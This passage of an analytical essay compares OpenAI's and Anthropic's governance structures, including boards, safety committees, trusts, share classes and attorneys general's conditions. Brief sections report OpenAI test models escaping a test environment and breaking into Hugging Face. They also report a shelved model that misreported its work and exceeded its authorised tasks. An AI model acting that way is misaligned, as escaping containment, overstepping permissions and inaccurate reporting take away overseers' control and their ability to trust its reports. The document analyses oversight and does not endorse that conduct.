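Other shareholders do have one power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate of incorporation, they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements. If every share has one vote and the two-thirds is a fraction of all shares, a Foundation with 26% could block a removal unless 90% of the other shares voted for it. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake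 fell to about 22% in March 2026, if the $122bn that OpenAI raised that month all paid for new shares. Removal would then need 86% of the other shares, or 74% if the stake fell to 10%. The Foundation therefore becomes less able to block removals whenever it sells shares to pay for grants.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, so the arrangement binds the investors much more tightly than it binds the Foundation's directors.

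### The safety clause and the committee

Delaware law lets the directors of a benefit corporation decide how much weight to give profit. But according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate lets directors consider only the mission when a decision concerns safety or security, and expressly bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. In the hypothetical early-release example, they would have to ignore the investors' expected $5bn gain.

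The clause does not define safety and security issues. A decision about a model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety and security issue. A decision to train the next model faster, or to sell to the military, could be described as either a safety question or a commercial one. Not For Private Gain criticises the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

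The Safety and Security Committee is responsible for applying the mission to particular models. In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and gave it the power to delay launches, where before it could only make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). It is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Its powers include halting a release even when the model's risks are within OpenAI's own limits (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

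Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers more than "existential concerns", and Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Outsiders cannot check how far the remit extends, because OpenAI has published neither the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority nor the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

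The certificate, which binds directors, contains the safety clause. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings no longer mentions safety, but the tax form does not bind directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreement, marks OpenAI down for removing safety from its mission, a popular criticism that overlooks the clause in the certificate.

### The attorneys general's conditions

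OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, which the two states set out in similar terms. Several confirm the powers described above. Others require the company to keep the same mission as the Foundation, publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow, and keep reducing risks to teenagers. The table lists the conditions meant to let the Foundation and the states check on the company.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Public record |
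|---|---|---|
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter will stay off the company's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Independence | A majority of the company's directors will be independent, in that board's own judgement | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Resources | The company will give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | No announced staff for oversight by September 2026 |
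| Public report | At least once a year, on progress towards the mission | None by September 2026, before the first was due |
| Meetings | Foundation directors will meet California's attorney general twice a year, and company executives every quarter | Private |
| Notice | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No known occasion |

A San Francisco court decides disputes over the California agreement, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The state can therefore enforce it on the public's behalf, whereas the public had no such representative for the social mission in the Ben & Jerry's contract. However, the state is entitled only to notice of a change and would have to sue to prevent one.

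Not For Private Gain checked all 20 conditions in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed it had met another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken: the safety clause, the duty to supply resources and the independence of directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

### Two boards, nearly the same people

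Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also has the advantage of giving those nine a right to the company's information. The nonprofit directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that he did not tell them what they needed to know.

The Foundation's strongest power is to remove the company's directors. If they put revenue ahead of safety, however, nine of the eleven people voting on whether to remove them would be voting on their own dismissal. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

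The second separate director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method for training models on human feedback. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public-relations move, because it came during an outcry over OpenAI's safety practices.

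The California text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. OpenAI's description of its structure fits that reading, since it says a director will "transition" to the Foundation alone. Delaware requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. OpenAI met the deadline by adding a newcomer, without removing anyone from the company's board.

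The choice of Paul Christiano is more encouraging than the timing of his appointment. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI would probably have chosen someone else if it only wanted a quiet director. He also understands the technical work, which most part-time directors do not. But he has one vote in eleven, and he and Kolter are the only committee members without a seat on the company's board.

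Many of the other directors have commercial interests connected to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with ties to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are large OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20bn contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. The safety clause, which excludes shareholders' interests, therefore relies on people with other reasons to want OpenAI to grow, though none of this proves that a director has voted for personal gain.

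### What the committee is known to have done

When OpenAI completed the deal, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen said the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The best evidence against Weissman's view is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

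The testimony shows that the committee's power is real, but it doesn't specify which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the delays cost OpenAI much. The delays may also have happened before the restructuring, because the committee has been able to delay launches since September 2024. A week's delay to finish some tests would be useful, but it would be little evidence of what the committee would do if the company stood to lose billions.

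In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the most serious safety failure of the year. Before any release, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". California's attorney general is investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

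The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known of the earlier warning signs. Nobody has said publicly whether it did. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

Part-time directors would struggle to spot such a problem on their own, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation's board already has the power to ask for help, such as a team of engineers. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs free of charge, and if the two disagree about what those are, the Foundation's board decides.

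Taylor's testimony suggests why it may not have asked. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's job. Still, he chairs both boards, and his answer gave the Foundation no part in safety work, which the attorneys general had tried hardest to protect.

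### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

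Jain is a company employee. Neither Rai's report nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays CNBC's account, mentions the committee. CNA mentions the shelving right after describing the safety clause, but does not report that the clause or the committee led to it. The public evidence therefore suggests that the company's management made the decision.

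The committee may still have been involved. Its two earlier requests for delay became widely known only because Kolter had to testify, so it could have made this one without an announcement. Management may also have dropped the model because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the structure would have worked without leaving public evidence. OpenAI could settle the question by stating when the committee reviewed the model and what it decided.

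Whoever decided, the case is a poor test of whether the mission can override profit. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its permissions is both dangerous and a bad product for businesses that want to delegate tasks to it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so customers had alternatives. Regulators and journalists were watching closely after the Hugging Face incident. An ordinary company with no public mission might well have made the same choice. A harder test would be a model that is very popular with customers and that only the committee considers too dangerous.

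### The country's largest charity

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14m. By 31 December 2025 it had about $167bn, including $140.2bn in shares and $26.8bn in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The figure was almost a year old when the filing became public in December 2026. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's shares alone are worth about $190bn at the March 2026 valuation.

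The Foundation has given away a tiny part of this. It made grants of $7.6m in 2024 and about $41m in 2025, when the money went to more than 200 organisations. In October 2025 it promised $25bn, mainly for health and AI resilience (work on making AI safer and preparing society for its risks), but set no timetable. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1bn over the next year for health research, AI resilience, jobs and communities. By early December 2026 it had approved $1bn of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It is therefore keeping to the March pledge, at least in grants approved.

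A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167bn in assets. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8bn. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, and the Foundation had few staff to spend the money well. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation named its first programme heads in March, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the work on AI resilience. In September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain finds the pace surprising because OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon, and money spent on resilience afterwards may be much less useful.

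The Foundation's interests can also conflict with the company's when the Foundation spends money. Independent safety research that it funds might expose faults in OpenAI's products. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If the company would otherwise have paid, the charity saved money for OpenAI's other shareholders. A larger conflict could arise from OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute all shareholders, or hand over shares the Foundation already holds.

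Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautions in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) against judging the charity by money alone, because whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is equally important. He is right, and this makes the committee's work more important than the grants, because a few billion dollars for medical research could not compensate the public for a disaster on the scale of the one in the early-release example.

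### A stock-market listing

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. The Class N shares should survive a listing, because their powers do not depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns. Not For Private Gain still wants OpenAI to confirm this, and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will continue. If investors demanded changes to those rights before buying, the changes would need the approval of the Foundation's board, and the states would get 21 days' notice of some of them.

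A listing would also make it easier for outsiders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because the stake that shareholders need would fall from 2% of the company to $2m of stock.

### Can a shareholder be a brake?

Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation will have for its charitable work. For the same reason, caution that lowers the share price reduces the Foundation's budget. In the early-release example, a Foundation with a 26% stake would gain an expected $1.3bn from the release, more than it pledged to give away over a year.

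Yet the shares alone should not make the Foundation reckless. Suppose its directors count each dollar of that gain as a dollar of benefit to humanity and weigh it against all of the outsiders' loss. They would refuse the release if the chance of disaster were above about 0.05%. Investors would accept a risk of up to 2%, and everyone taken together would accept up to 0.18%. The Foundation would be stricter than both because it receives only about a quarter of the gain but counts all of the harm.

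This result depends on directors counting the harm honestly, and nobody knows the real probability. A director who has a budget to protect and relies on the company's staff for information may find it easy to believe the lower of two estimates. The safety clause should help, since it excludes shareholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a shareholder. But a director could argue that money for curing diseases is the mission, and the clause does not clearly rule out that argument.

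The warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if the price rises more than tenfold, is harder to defend. If no new shares are issued, a tenfold rise would take OpenAI's value from about $500bn to $5tn. Suppose the company could choose between a cautious plan that makes it worth $4tn for certain after 15 years and a gamble with even odds of $8tn or nothing. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average either way, but its warrant is worthless under the cautious plan and valuable if the gamble succeeds. The warrant therefore gives the charity a reason to favour the kind of bet that the old profit cap made investors wary of.

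Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also rewards speed. OpenAI's description suggests that only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts, so delaying a model a few months for testing should cost the Foundation little. The incentive to move fast would be stronger in the last years before the deadline if the price were close to the target.

The Foundation could reduce its dependence on the share price by selling ordinary shares after a listing and investing the money elsewhere. At the March valuation of $852bn, it could raise the promised $25bn by selling less than 3% of the company. It would keep its power to appoint directors, though other shareholders would find it somewhat easier to remove them. It could also give up the warrant, or exchange it for ordinary shares of equal value, without losing any control.

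## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and stock-market listing

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and also gains when OpenAI's shares rise. Anthropic separated those roles in 2023 by letting trustees with no financial stake elect some of its directors, and eventually most of them. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, just after giving its seven founders a special share that carries slightly more than half the votes on general matters. The trustees and the founders now hold nearly all the power that shareholders normally have, so it matters who would prevail if they disagreed.

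### A trust without beneficiaries

TIME reported that all seven founders had worked at OpenAI and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter. The founders formed Anthropic as a Delaware benefit corporation in 2021. In its original certificate of incorporation, the company promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

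The founders did not think benefit corporation status was enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. Investment documents from 2021 therefore provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries. Anthropic's five trustees must use their powers to ensure the company balances its investors' returns, the interests of those it affects and its public benefit. Their power comes from Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove certain directors.

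The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues describe the trustees as having a broad right to ask the company for information and resources. The company may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum user loops (2026), lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one of these. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday business to the directors and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that managers test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

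The trust has no beneficiaries who could hold the trustees to its purpose, so the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. But the trustees chose several of the company's directors, and shareholders have little reason to enforce a costly mission. Published accounts of the trust mention no public official who could enforce it, whereas two state attorneys general can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's commitments.

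### Filling the seats

Anthropic planned for the trustees to elect one of its five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. It promised them a majority within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, puts the deadline at September 2027.

By December 2023 the trustees had the right to fill one board seat, Anthropic told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In May 2024 they appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that it was the trust, because other shareholders had elected the directors in the remaining seats. On 14 April 2026 the trustees added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive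 of the drug maker Novartis. Counting Liddell, they had then chosen four of the seven directors on the board, which had grown since 2023.

That majority lasted only a few weeks, because Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by early October, so they had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic had kept its promise more than a year early, but in the trust's first three years the directors it chose outnumbered the others only briefly.

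The trustees have also changed. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees as of that October: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic had announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in January 2026, but he was not on the list.

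The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. That may be partly deliberate. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who wrote about OpenAI's crisis, has argued for overseers who see the risks differently from developers. The trustees are probably better at judging an executive's honesty than a model's test results, for which they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on experts they hired.

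### Five classes of share

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a document describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
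| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the founders | None | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | None | A single share that elects and removes Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |

Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one director. Now the Class F and Class A holders together elect all directors except the Class T directors. In September the directors they elect were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and a third person the company had not yet named.

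In 2024, TIME raised the concern that Anthropic might struggle to withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had provided most of its recent $7bn in funding. Class N shares address this concern because they carry no votes, and they generally become Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. But Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI either, and it still influenced the company through the money and computers it provided. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800bn, so its suppliers may have more influence over it than its shareholders.

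### How the founders vote their share

The Class F share's votes adjust so that they always make up 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares had 10bn votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04bn, and if Anthropic then issued another 2bn Class A shares, that would rise to about 12.05bn. The founders can therefore give away their stock, and Anthropic can issue more, without weakening the founders' control.

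The founders themselves hold about 1.7bn Class A shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly 10% of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a similar fraction of its equity, but no one person controls Anthropic in that way. The seven founders each have one vote in Founder LLC, and any four can decide how to vote the share, though some decisions need more than a majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member of Founder LLC.

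If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum. For example, if three founders supported a merger, three opposed it and one abstained, while 60% of the Class A votes were in favour, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 and the merger would pass. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote when the founders are deadlocked.

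The founders' share has no fixed expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, it begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Founders lose their membership if they leave the company, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Reuters also mentions the founders' successors, so the share might outlast the founders. If only three members remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, except on decisions that need more than a majority.

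Once the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trustees do not choose. Reuters reported in The Standard that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A buyer of most Class A shares would need several years to replace those directors, and the trustees would still elect the rest. The trustees' influence would therefore grow after most of the founders had gone.

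Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared Anthropic's seven drafts of the filing and found that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share in a later draft. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. Legal 500 thinks it was sensible to add the share before listing, since the founders of the internet company Cloudflare are being sued in Delaware for trying to add such control seven years after their listing.

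### Who can overrule the trustees

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which condenses an Associated Press story, the trustees elect three of Anthropic's seven directors directly. They nominate a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) and most other reports omit this condition and state that the trustees appoint four of the seven. The cover of Anthropic's filing allows for the condition by stating that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors.

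Reuters confirms that Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee. This committee limits the trustees' power. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

Anthropic's trustees can fill three of the seven board seats on their own, and four founders who agree can fill another three. The two groups must fill the last seat together. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and the three directors they elect alone would need one more vote to do so. OpenAI's outside directors were in a similar position in 2023, when they needed Ilya Sutskever's vote to dismiss Sam Altman.

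The trustees can also lose their power altogether. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without their consent. This override is well established, but the reported threshold of 85% is unconfirmed. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues have published a percentage, and loops found no provision in the certificate for overriding the trust, so any such rule was presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

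Since the listing, according to NPR, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", and Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' rights. Both statements may be consistent with the rule NPR describes. If the Class F share counted towards the majority, its 50.1% would meet the second condition by itself, so that condition matters only if other votes are needed. Those could include employees' votes, since Anthropic created Class E to let employees vote on certain limited matters. The public accounts do not settle exactly how the two groups of votes combine, but they agree that the founders' approval is necessary and not sufficient.

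| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Three Class T directors | The trustees |
| The other Class T director | The trustees, with the nominating committee's consent |
| The remaining three directors | Class F and Class A holders, so the founders if four of them agree |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the board |
| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders and a majority of other votes, probably including employees' |

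The change protects the trustees from outside investors, who can no longer end the trust without the founders. It also makes the trustees more dependent on the founders, though any one founder could stop the trust from being ended.

In the invented example of the early release, suppose the trustees' three directors vote to delay the model and the founders' three vote to release it. The director whom both sides approved would decide. If that director chose delay, the founders could ask shareholders and employees to dissolve the trust, and investors as a group, who expect to gain $5bn from the release, would have a financial reason to agree. But the founders would have to be unanimous. They would also have to explain in public why they were removing the company's best-known safeguard over a dispute about safety, and that embarrassment may protect the trustees more than the voting rules do.

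The founders may also have a less visible option, which is to give up Anthropic's benefit corporation status. Unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar than Delaware law, the founders' three directors and the jointly chosen one could propose the change, and the founders could approve it with their Class F share. The trust would remain, but the directors would no longer have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

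Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trustees can block important company decisions. The arrangements published in 2023 gave them only advance notice of such decisions, and loops's account of the certificate from early October 2026 still mentions only notice. The Bilanz article may refer to newer rights in the filing, or just to the trustees' ability to act through the directors they elect.

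### What the structure protects against

No bidder can buy control of Anthropic on the market. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Fear of a takeover drives amoral drift, and this arrangement removes that fear. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, another version of the Associated Press story, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on how takeover pressure works in an ordinary company. In his example, Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk unfit to run it, but his offer was so high that refusing would have breached their duties. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and so could the founders.

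Shareholders who want faster growth have little power. They can sue over a breach of duty, but they cannot replace the board. Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

The structure does much less about the financial incentives of people inside the company. NPR reports that each founder's stake is worth more than $20bn and Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Tallarita told NPR that a safety decision that hurts profits will move the share price and give investors reason to press the company. Employees with shares will also see the value of their holdings fall within minutes of such a decision.

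That is a worry if employees help to decide whether the trust survives, since the OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 also had valuable shares to protect. But many people joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told NPR. Such employees might defend the trustees against the founders. If Anthropic requires employees' consent to end the trust, that would be a better safeguard than leaving the choice to the founders alone, though it would weaken as people who joined for the mission left.

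Concentrating power in the seven founders has its own drawbacks. Fried and Reiter, who worry about mission guardians with no money at risk, would find the founders more reassuring than the trustees. But the founders run the business the trustees are supposed to check, and may be slow to see its dangers. Jesse Fried, speaking to Fortune (2026) mainly about OpenAI, said that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term" and that its designers should imagine less congenial successors. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and public shareholders have no way to remove bad trustees as long as the founders tolerate them.

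### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic committed about 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg counts 846.8m Class N shares, worth about $70bn at the offering price of $83. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the money may go to nonprofits, to communities that lose work to automation, or to other problems AI creates. The fund may not pay for political contributions or lobbying. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above set baselines.

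The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until the fund gives its money away, that money belongs to a business, and charity law does not restrict it to charitable purposes. Anthropic's board can therefore spend it more flexibly, but no attorney general protects it as charitable property, and the board decides what counts as a public benefit. The fund has no votes and appoints no directors, so it affects how Anthropic shares its gains but not whether the company takes a risk.

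The possible extra 2% resembles the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, because both tie charitable giving to rapid growth. But the extra 2% should distort decisions less, because the board can refuse it and nobody who runs the fund has a separate say over releases.

The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes. At the offering price, the seven of them would give about $113bn in total and keep about $4bn each. In the early-release example, founders who own 10% of the company would expect to gain $500m from the release and, after honouring the pledge, keep $100m between them. The smaller sum is less tempting, but founders who care about their chosen causes may still want the other $400m, just as the OpenAI Foundation has reason to want more money for its grants.

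The pledge also partly explains why the founders' share exists. Founders who gave away 80% of ordinary voting stock would lose most of their votes. With the Class F share, Lichtenberg reports, a founder can give away 98% and still have a say in how the 50.1% is voted. This is good for the charities, but it leaves control with people who have less and less money at stake in the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

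Anthropic warned in its filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of Class A stock. Pursuing its public benefit might mean delaying or abandoning commercial opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, summarising a CNBC report, adds that Anthropic expected the structure to hinder unwanted mergers and offers for its shares. The company also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

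Because Anthropic warned buyers that it might hold back a model, an investor who lost money when it did so would find it hard to claim that the company had misled them, as Unilever's investors claimed over Ben & Jerry's.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic was less direct about the dangers of its technology. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", and that it could not be sure its safeguards would be adequate. Mowshowitz thinks that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to bear costs for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as ruling out slowing its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

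Dario Amodei sounded firmer at the Nasdaq ceremony on 19 November, where he said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and would not give in to business pressure. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can delay one unsafe model without slowing its research in general. A speech creates no duty that a shareholder or trustee could enforce, though it makes a later retreat more embarrassing.

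### How investors priced it

The offering raised a record $81.3bn, and Anthropic raised another $26bn in a private share sale. The public shares were about 6% of the company. The Associated Press reported that they closed 17% above the offering price on the first day. Fortune reported that they fell below the offering price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

Some observers had expected investors to pay less for shares with so little power. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that benefit corporation status could lead some of them to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing but thought it could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its assessment. It was waiting to learn, among other things, whether the Amodeis would have founder control.

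The size of the sale shows that investors would accept the structure at this price, but not whether they would have paid more without it. The structure stayed the same while the shares fell below $83 and then rose to about $120, so investors were mostly reacting to other things, such as the company's growth. Class A and Class N shares have identical economic rights, so the difference between their prices would normally show what a vote is worth, but Class N shares do not trade on Nasdaq. Even if they did, a vote that almost never affects the outcome should be worth very little.

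Evidence from other companies doesn't settle the matter either. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may help a company plan for the long term, but founders of the most promising companies can also demand control more easily, and their companies would probably have done well anyway. Investors may also have become used to such terms, since 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had multiple share classes, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

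### A trust that has not had to overrule anyone

No public evidence shows that the trustees have opposed the founders on a major decision. Gadinis told NPR that their agreement had helped Anthropic delay the release of its Mythos model for several months, but that the company felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners.

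Anthropic has made decisions that cost it money. It refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 negotiations broke down and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has also declined to build image and video generators, saying it wanted the computing power for research and safety, though this may also have been a sound business choice. These cases suggest that the founders will sometimes put other aims ahead of revenue, but they don't show what the trustees would do if the founders stopped doing so.

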